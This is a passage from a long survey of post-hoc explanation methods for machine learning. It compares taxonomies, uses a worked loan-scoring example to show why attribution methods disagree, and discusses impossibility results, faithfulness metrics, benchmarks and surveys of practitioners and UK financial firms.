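Sources also disagree about which family counterfactuals belong to. McDermid and colleagues classify them as examples, Speith puts them under feature relevance, and Schwalbe and Finzel give them their own category. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) groups them with prototypes as "contrasts and differences".

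Counterfactuals seem to fit best in a category of their own. They support different conclusions from relevance scores, so classifying both as feature relevance hides the difference that matters most to the applicant.

Speith also proposes a combined taxonomy, which adds functioning, result and output format to the standard distinctions and lets a method belong to several categories at once. Functioning corresponds closely to extraction mechanism, and result to family. The taxonomy has no separate entry for drivers, so it also places TCAV under feature relevance, and Speith suggests subcategories for the type of feature. The four-part scheme handles TCAV more neatly by listing concepts as TCAV's drivers.

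Output format is a less useful addition. One of the reviewed taxonomies lists SHAP's output as numerical and integrated gradients' output as visual, although both methods return one number per feature. In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to argue that a saliency map and a feature-importance chart can express the same things if they cover the same number of features. Their claim is about content, not readability, and a list of 50,000 pixel scores is impractical to read even though it has the same content as a heat map.

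### Are the four parts independent?

One part of a method's classification rarely determines another. LIME and anchors both query the model on altered inputs, but LIME returns scores and anchors return a rule. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP return the same kind of score by different computations. Still, some combinations are empty or nearly so:

| Combination | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal components, by queries alone | Impossible | Models with different internals can have identical outputs |
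| Training examples, by queries alone | Impossible in general | Different training data can produce the same model |
| An approve-or-refuse decision, by gradients | Useless | The gradient is zero except at the threshold |
| Single pixels, in a rule | Possible but unreadable | A condition on one pixel means nothing to a person |
| The whole model, in a counterfactual | Rare | A counterfactual normally starts from one case |

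Queries cannot identify components. For example, both ways of writing the lender's formula give every applicant the same score, so no number of queries could show whether 2·S·G is a separate term.

The last row of the table looks more like an opportunity for a new method. A lender could search for the single change that would get the most refused applicants approved, which would be a counterfactual about the model's general behaviour. So an empty cell may point to a useful new method, but someone first has to check that it isn't empty for a good reason.

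### Do drivers cause the target?

The scheme's original definition of drivers uses the word "causing", which suits only some methods. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability distribution. By that standard, the savings figure on the application form causes the score, because changing the figure changes the score. Other drivers have a weaker relation to the target:

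| Relation | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a specific change | Removing a feature, counterfactuals, interventions on activations | Removing the applicant's income lowers the score by 3 |
| Sensitivity to a tiny change | Gradients, TCAV | A tiny change in the applicant's income has no effect |
| Association in the data | Conditional Shapley values | A feature that the model ignores can get a high score |
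| Similarity | Nearest examples, prototypes | A similar applicant's approval had no effect on this one |

Both income results are correct, but a reader who took the zero gradient to mean that income was not a cause would be wrong about the source of half the applicant's points. Conditional Shapley values are a clearer mismatch because they can credit a feature the model doesn't use, even though changing that feature never changes the output.

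Some researchers use the word "causal" even more narrowly. Sokol and Flach warn that most explanations, including LIME's, are not causal. Sarpong and Commey likewise hold that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These warnings are correct about causes in the world outside the model.

They are too strong about the model. LIME manipulates the model's inputs, so its results are imperfect evidence of what changes the output. A neutral definition of drivers, such as "what the target is explained by", avoids the dispute. Whoever gives the explanation should then state separately which relation the method measured.

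### What the scheme leaves out

Two explanations can have the same four-part classification and still differ in ways that matter to the people using them:

| Missing information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Savings can count for or against the same applicant, depending on the baseline |
| Model access | The lender can compute gradients, but an applicant who sees only a decision cannot |
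| Cost | Exact Shapley values are practical for the lender's three features but not for hundreds |
| Uncertainty | The main reason given for a refusal can change when someone reruns the method |
| Audience | A loan officer may understand scores that an applicant would misread as advice |
| Purpose | An applicant who wants a loan needs a different explanation from an engineer looking for an error |

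Sokol and Flach cover most of this with a fact sheet for each method. The sheet has 36 entries in five groups: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. The entries include computational cost, audience, purpose, stability and the types of model to which the method applies. The baseline has no entry of its own and would have to go under caveats and assumptions.

The completed sheet for LIME shows why the extra detail is useful. By default, LIME's software bins numerical features before it generates altered copies of the case. As a result, the copies resemble a sample from the whole dataset more than a neighbourhood of the case, although weighting by distance partly corrects this. The software then draws random values from within each bin to query the model, which adds another source of randomness. Another program could implement LIME without the bins and give different scores,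 but still have the same row in the table of 14 methods.

Sokol and Flach acknowledge that an exhaustive fact sheet takes a lot of time and labour, but some entries add little information. The LIME sheet's entries for chronology, coherence and novelty, for example, contain only a note that LIME does not take them into account. A fact sheet is therefore better for checking one method before using it than for getting an overview of many.

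Speith suggests adding fidelity, or faithfulness, as a dimension, and expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals. The evidence for that is mixed. Guided Backpropagation uses a network's internals, yet its maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the weights. Faithfulness also depends on the model being explained. LIME can fit a linear model perfectly but missed nearly half of the local variation in Patel's random forest. It makes more sense to measure faithfulness for each application than to give each method a permanent rating.

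Purpose is the basis of Yao's own taxonomy, which has four types of explanation. For the lender, they might answer these questions:

| Type | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Expose the model's inner workings | Which term in the formula gives too many points? |
| Explication | Make an output understandable | Why did this applicant score 6? |
| Expectation | Find stable generalisations | How do scores usually change with a guarantor? |
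| Role | Justify the use of the model | Why does the lender score applicants automatically? |

Yao judges each type of explanation by whether it helps someone make the kind of change they want. An explanation for an engineer succeeds if it leads to a repair, whatever its form. This criterion is better than the four-part scheme for deciding whether an explanation succeeded, but worse for telling methods apart, since an engineer and an applicant might both use Shapley values. Post-hoc methods alone cannot provide a role explanation, because the reasons for using a model lie outside the model.

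### Broader and finer schemes

Schwalbe and Finzel take the broadest approach. They reviewed more than 50 surveys of XAI, merged their terms into one taxonomy and used it to classify more than 50 methods. The taxonomy has three main branches: the problem, the system that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging it. These cover details that the four-part scheme omits, such as the type of input data, whether users can give feedback, and how stable the explanations are. Someone drawing up requirements for an explanation system would find this taxonomy more useful than the four-part scheme.

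Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy does not separate drivers from targets. It classifies influence functions as a global method that explains how the model develops during training. The four-part scheme is more exact because it identifies the loss on one test case as the target and training examples as the drivers.

Large classification tables also contain mistakes. Schwalbe and Finzel's text correctly describes partial dependence as global and the equivalent curves for individual cases as local, but their table reverses the two labels.

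Precise definitions do not prevent such mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues, who consider existing taxonomies subjective, call a method model-specific if it receives the model's parameters and model-agnostic if it does not. This distinction records model access well. But they list ACE, which finds concepts automatically, as model-agnostic, even though it clusters a network's activations. Schwalbe and Finzel correctly list it as model-specific.

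Finer schemes cover fewer methods but specify them more exactly. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use one with four choices for explanations based on features:

- whether to replace missing features with a single baseline, or to use marginal or conditional removal
- whether to explain one prediction, the variance of the predictions or the model's error
- whether to count none, a share or all of a feature's interactions
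- whether to explain by single features or by groups

For single features, the other three choices give 27 combinations. Once the baseline or reference data are fixed, each combination defines an exact formula, so two people who choose the same one should get the same numbers, apart from estimation error.

The choice about interactions shows what this adds. It separates three earlier explanations of the refused applicant's score, all with the zero baseline:

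| Interactions counted | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: add each feature alone | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A share: Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All: remove each feature alone | 3 | 3 | 2 |

All three methods explain one output in terms of input features, give scores, and can work by querying the model on altered inputs. The four-part scheme can separate them only if the extraction mechanism includes exactly how each method summarises the resulting outputs.

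The choices in *GRANITE* do not include the path along which a method collects gradients or the rule by which it passes relevance back through a network. Sarpong and Commey add both, and their scheme is the better one for specifying integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. But it excludes counterfactuals, rules and training examples, and treats concepts only as a boundary case. The refused applicant might reasonably want a counterfactual instead of scores, and the four-part scheme can compare the two.

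## Why methods disagree and what benchmarks can settle

For the refused loan applicant, the gradient ranks savings first and income last, while Shapley values with the zero baseline rank income first.

| Method | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows the effect of a small change, and a small raise adds nothing because the applicant's income is already above the cap. Income still supplied three of the six points, which is what the Shapley values measure. If a lender called either ranking "the most important factors", the applicant would have to guess whether that meant the effect of a small change or the source of the points.

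### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

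The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers could not be compared between methods, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six metrics. The last column compares the two rankings above, using the top two features for the first four metrics.

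| Metric | What it measures | Gradient and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that the methods have in common | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share of top features in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of top features in common, with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in the same position, with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | −0.5 |
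| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 1/3 |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets, using models that ranged from logistic regression to large neural networks. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

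| Data | Finding |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants |
| German credit applications, 20 features | Disagreement was generally stronger than on COMPAS |
| News sentences | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
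| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

Some of the metrics are easy to misread. COMPAS has seven features, and two random orderings of them share 71% of their top five on average, so high feature agreement on COMPAS means little. Rank agreement, in contrast, can be misleadingly low. If two methods order the features identically except that one puts a feature first and the other puts it last, every other feature moves by one position and the metric falls to zero.

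### How people resolved the disagreements

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for a neural network's COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so the 68% figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

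When people saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0%. Of the reasons they gave, 33% were that one method was inherently better, for example because its theory was more rigorous or its paper more recent. Another 32% were that an explanation matched intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows which explanation was more faithful to the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model ought to look odd.

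The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from only 14 people who said they had encountered the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring whichever method was easiest to implement; five had no solution; and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) makes disagreements easier to see by displaying TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, LIME and a model's rules side by side, so that experts can compare them with what they know about the subject. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. But users judge agreement by eye, and expert knowledge is a better test of whether the model is sensible than of which explanation describes the model correctly.

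### Checking whether a disagreement is substantive

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. A probability and its log-odds are different outputs, and pixels and regions are different features.
2. Compare the baselines and the ways of removing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation.
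4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain it.

The gradient and the Shapley values of the applicant's score fail the second check, because the gradient has no baseline. Many of Krishna and colleagues' comparisons fail it too. Their results are not evidence that any method malfunctioned, but they still matter to practitioners, who treat these methods as alternatives.

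Removing each of the applicant's features alone gives 3, 3 and 2, whereas their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. These results pass all the checks, since both methods use the same score, features and baseline, and both calculations are exact. The results differ because savings and the guarantor interact in the lender's formula, so the disagreement is informative about the formula but doesn't show that either method is wrong.

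Sarpong and Commey's protocol doesn't check whether the methods follow the same path from the baseline to the input, though their own analysis implies that it should. Integrated gradients and Shapley values could pass every step and still divide an interaction differently because their paths differ.

### Regions where explanations agree

GRANITE, which Herbinger and colleagues published in January 2026, looks for groups of cases in which different explanations agree. It deals with disagreement caused by interactions between features and by correlations that make marginal and conditional removal differ.

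The applicant's savings get 1 point if a method counts none of the interaction, 2 if it counts a share and 3 if it counts all of it. Among applicants with a guarantor, however, the formula becomes 3·min(I, 1) + 3·S, which has no interaction. If the baseline also has a guarantor, all three methods give 3 points to income and 3 to savings.

GRANITE finds such groups automatically. It tries many ways of splitting the data in two, recalculates both explanations on each side, and keeps the split that most reduces their disagreement. It then repeats this within each group, up to a set depth, and removes splits that reduce the disagreement only slightly.

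Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, as a range across the models.

| Explanations compared | Source of disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect curves for single cases and their average | Interactions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
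| Permutation importance and the importance of each feature alone | Interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional and marginal effect curves | Correlations | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | Correlations | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

The regions can be informative in themselves. One split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

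The method works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect changes smoothly, the method may need too many regions for anyone to read. Agreement also comes partly from narrowing the question. Among applicants who all have a guarantor, the guarantor gets no points, so these explanations can't show an applicant how much having one affected the score.

A more drastic approach is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this that lets a developer control how much the methods disagree. This approach goes beyond post-hoc explanation because it changes the model, and two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

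### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the disagreements by showing that eight methods do the same kind of job. Each one fits a linear model g to the original model f over altered versions of the input:

choose g to minimise the average of ℓ(f, g) over the altered inputs

Here the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether g must match the model's outputs or its gradients.

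| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus a vanishingly small amount of noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | The input plus noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The input multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradients |
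| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, with different weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Outputs |

This explains the applicant's two rankings. The gradient describes how the formula behaves very close to the applicant, and KernelSHAP describes how it behaves over applications with some features removed. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework.

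Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation's error is small everywhere in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. Here d is the worst-case error of the best possible g over all inputs. If f is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

For the applicant, the gradient gives the approximation 6 + 0·(I − 2) + 3·(S − 1) + 2·(G − 1). It is very accurate for small changes in income and savings. For someone with the same savings and guarantor but no income, it predicts a score of 6, whereas the real score is 3.

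The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may not matter to the person using the explanation. For example, an applicant deciding whether to save a little more doesn't need an explanation that is accurate for people without an income. Nobody can say which explanation is best until someone specifies the changes they want to know about.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods that exactly recover the model when it is linear. For the model f(x) = 2x and an input of 3, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weight, 2. The other five methods return 6, the weight times the input, so Han and colleagues advise against using them unmodified on continuous data. This seems too strict, because 6 is a correct answer for someone who wants to know how much the feature contributed compared with an input of zero.

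Their experiments support the theorem more directly. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the researchers replaced the features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

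### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model behaves near the input. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

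SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue as simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally qualify.

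Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might respond to the feature nearby, such as rising or falling. For any rule that uses only the attribution to tell them apart,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising the second behaviour, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first, each taken for the model in the class where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

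The lending example shows why. Here are three possible income terms for the lender's formula:

| Income term | Value at income 0 | Value at income 2 | Attribution to income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·min(I, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 1.5·I | 0 | 3 | 3 | Raises the score |
| 6·min(I, 1) − 3·max(0, I − 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | Lowers the score |

Every complete and linear method gives income 3 points in all three cases. Completeness ties the attributions to the difference in the model's output between two distant points, and the output can vary almost arbitrarily between them. An applicant who sees "income: 3" therefore can't tell whether a raise would help. Similarly, an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature.

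### What the theorem leaves open

Despite the theorem, the 3 points can be a correct account of the difference from the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features such as the guarantor, or model classes as simple as linear functions. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

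The models in the theorem's proof receive the same attribution from every complete and linear method, so these methods can agree perfectly and still be uninformative. The theorem therefore does not show that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it for that claim.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might still work well for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction.

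SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the questions were about single pixels, which few people would ask about.

An attribution would be more informative with a guarantee about the model. A promise from the lender that a higher income never lowers the score would rule out the third income term, though not the second. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the general point that local explanations reveal nothing definite about a decision function unless the developer asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

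Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and we want to detect a change of size ε within a distance δ. They show that n random queries can do this with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

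The applicant could find out how a particular raise would change the score with one query, by resubmitting the application with the new income. An income of 2.5, for example, gives a score of 6. This is more reliable than any attribution, but the lender must accept test applications and the applicant must know which change to test.

### Scoring faithfulness

In a deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness, the evaluator removes features in the order the explanation ranks them, most important first, and records the model's output. If the output falls quickly, the ranking probably put the features that mattered first. An insertion test adds the features to an empty input in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

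The two rankings of the applicant's features show how much the result depends on the way features are altered:

| Test | Shapley ranking | Gradient ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset features to zero, in order | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 6, 3, 3, 0 | Shapley values |
| Reduce only the top feature by 10% | 6, 6 | 6, 5.7 | Gradient |

Other common metrics include:

- Comprehensiveness: how far the output falls when the evaluator removes the selected features. Higher is better.
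- Sufficiency: how far the output falls when the evaluator keeps only the selected features. Lower is better.
- Infidelity: how badly the attributions predict the effects of random changes. If c is a change and φ the attributions, it is the average of [c · φ − (f(x) − f(x − c))]². Lower is better.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that metrics like these can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose one explanation of the applicant's score selects only income and another selects only savings. Removing either feature lowers the score by 3, so the explanations tie on comprehensiveness. Keeping only income leaves 3 points and keeping only savings leaves 1, so the income explanation does better on sufficiency. The metrics differ because savings earn most of their points only when the guarantor is also present.

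Infidelity depends on which random changes the evaluator makes to the input. Very small changes favour the gradient almost by definition. Sarpong and Commey note that, for any given distribution of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a kind of smoothed gradient.

Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs, which may themselves cause the output to fall. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) addresses this by removing the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and training a new model. If accuracy falls more than after removing random features, the ranking was informative. But, as with feature ablation, the result describes models other than the one in use, and retraining for every method takes a lot of computation.

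### Do the metrics agree?

Benchmark suites such as OpenXAI (2022) and LATEC (2024) evaluated many methods with many metrics. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites evidence that many metrics for saliency maps were unreliable. Newer work has measured how much metrics agree.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that turns a method's explanations into a simple predictor and tests how well that predictor reproduces the model's outputs on new data. The paper compares this metric's ranking of four explanation methods with the rankings from established metrics, across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. The average rank correlation was 0.452 with a metric called faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity.

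These correlations are too low for choosing the best method. Among four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the method in third place on one metric comes first on the other. Pooling all the results raised the correlation with the faithfulness correlation metric to 0.628, but that figure includes differences between datasets and models, which don't help in choosing a method for a particular model.

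An explanation method can also directly optimise the metric used to evaluate it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves, and measures faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. This is reasonable for someone who wants exactly the ranking that scores best on these curves, but a high score is then weak evidence of faithfulness in any other sense. The paper's additional tests are therefore more informative, including one that looks for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class.

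*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a less demanding test, which measures how often changing the top-ranked feature affects the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. A method could pass this test every time and still rank all the features between them in the wrong order.

### Planted ground truth

Another approach is to create data for which the right explanation is known. Ordinary photographs are unsuitable because a network may recognise an object by its background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore places geometric shapes on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes are unrelated to the class, so a heat map that highlights them is wrong, assuming the network learned to use the shapes.

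For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records where the pattern is. For tables, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates data with 20 features, most of them noise, so a good method should give the noise features little credit.

These benchmarks can show that a method highlights irrelevant features. Checking how a method divides credit among the relevant features is harder, because the benchmark needs its own definition of importance. For its non-linear datasets, *AGOP-IxG* calculates the true attributions by multiplying each feature by its gradient. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines a feature's importance as the change in the output after an intervention on that feature.

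For the loan applicant, the first definition gives income 0 points, and the second gives it 3 if the intervention resets income to zero. Gradient × input would therefore be right about income on one benchmark and wrong on the other, and the reverse would hold for Shapley values. *AGOP-IxG* proposes a method based on gradient × input, so its benchmark may favour that method.

A trained model can also differ from the formula that generated its data, and Chaszczewicz cites evidence that results on planted data may not carry over to real data. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers that reduces the first problem. The evaluator plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the answer, and verifies that the trained model uses it before checking whether each explanation method ranks that word near the top. A developer who suspects a similar shortcut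 in a similar model can learn from the results which methods are likely to find it.

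## How practitioners choose today

Benchmarks seem to have little influence on which methods people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods and asked each about a recent project. The most common reasons for choosing a method were convenience and popularity.

| Reason for choosing the method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
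| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% |

Respondents could give several reasons, so some who chose an easy method may also have checked the research behind it. The survey question covered only the choice of a technique within a class, such as SHAP over LIME, not the choice between scores and counterfactuals. None of the four reasons was that the method suited the question the respondent wanted to answer, so the results can't show how often people considered that.

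The sample is small, with 24 people from universities and six from industry. Even if it had been random, the true share of people who choose a method for its rigorous research could be from about 15% to 45%. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

Nine other respondents used only interpretable models, and six of them cited rigorous research. Perhaps those who care most about rigour tend to avoid post-hoc methods, but nine people are too few to generalise from.

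### The methods people use

Feature attribution was the most common choice, used by 24 of the 34 respondents. Ten used concepts, nine used counterfactuals and three used training examples. In the research papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, however, concepts were a more common topic than feature attribution.

The 24 users of feature attribution named 16 techniques, so no technique can have had more than nine users. The 16 people who gave popularity as a reason therefore can't all have meant the same technique.

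Experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, chose more uniformly. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 of them, ten from companies and five from universities. Eight used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Everyone used SHAP or LIME, and some added other methods to compare the results or to get a different type of explanation. Many of their projects involved classifying text, such as detecting hate speech, which suits SHAP and LIME.

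The best evidence from industry comes from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that used AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%) were the most popular, and over half of firms used three or more methods. These figures count firms, so a firm that used SHAP on only one of its fifty models would count as a user.

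SHAP may be popular in finance for a good technical reason. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, accounted for 32% of the firms' AI uses, and the next most common model type for 10%. TreeSHAP can explain such models quickly and without sampling noise. But the published results don't include firms' reasons for choosing SHAP.

There is less evidence for the public sector and health. Moshkovitz and colleagues' full sample of 43 included one government employee, who used only interpretable models. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) describes a survey in which clinicians and medical students rank four methods by how understandable and reasonable they are. The researchers screened out examples with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This makes the comparison fairer, but the rankings can't show how often each method would produce such errors in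 a hospital.

### Are users satisfied?

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% of respondents said the method had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4% said moderately. The NLP experts were much less content. Only four of the 15 said their current methods were sufficient.

These results are compatible, because a method can help with a project and still fall short of what its user wanted. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, who also worked with language models, complained of slow explanations and high computing costs. This sample has its own biases, since most of the 94 people the researchers contacted did not take part.

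Satisfaction is weak evidence that a method works. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trusted explanation tools too much and misread their output. People can also be satisfied with explanations they never checked. Of the 34 respondents in the newer survey, five assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and three did not check and were unsure.

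Of those who did check the explanations, the largest share (44.1%) compared them with expert knowledge, which is a better test of the model than of the explanation. Only 35.3% used a quantitative metric, and 11.8% ran a user study.

Ease of use can also affect which explanation method people prefer. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, asked software experts to evaluate explanations of a model that detects reports of design shortcuts that cause problems later. The experts found both SHAP and LIME useful but generally preferred LIME because it was clearer and easier to use. Their preference is a good reason to show them LIME's output, provided someone else has checked that the output is faithful to the model.

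### What has changed since 2020

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues found that most organisations' explanations served engineers debugging models rather than the people the models affected. Engineers and researchers were still the most common audience in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey (61.8%), but half of respondents also wrote explanations for experts in other fields, and 29.4% did so for non-experts. The two samples differ too much to establish a trend.

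Regulators now pay attention to explanations for customers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FCA report, lists practices that concern the FCA, including giving consumers technical explanations they cannot understand and assuming without testing that AI outputs are clear.

The models have changed even more. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the latest UK survey. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of AI uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions changed between the two surveys, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The shift affects the choice of explanation method because a score for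 each feature suits a lending model better than a system that generates text.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several wanted to focus more on testing and monitoring outcomes.

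A lender could learn from outcome testing that its system refuses too many good borrowers. But the results wouldn't show a refused applicant which change would have led to approval, so outcome testing can't replace explanations of individual decisions.

### Why people find it hard to choose

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 23.5% of respondents said they had not known which method to choose. This probably understates the difficulty, because someone who confidently picks an unsuitable method would not report a problem. The difficulty has several causes, and fixing one would not fix the others.

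Vague goals are one cause. The most common goals were enhancing trust and understanding patterns in the data (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). "Enhancing trust" does not specify a target, and an explanation could increase trust by making a bad model look good. The other two goals can require different methods, such as Shapley values with conditional removal for understanding the data and with marginal removal for debugging the model. Practitioners also use basic terms differently. Seven of Dhaini and colleagues' 15 interviewees used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and the others distinguished between them.

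Another cause is that nobody can know all the options. The 34 respondents named 40 techniques, and 77% of the research papers in the same study proposed new ones. An analyst who knows only attribution methods will answer every question with scores, including the applicant's question about how to get a loan. Reading more papers may not help much, because the technical problems researchers solve often have no clear link to the tasks practitioners have in mind, as Chaszczewicz observes.

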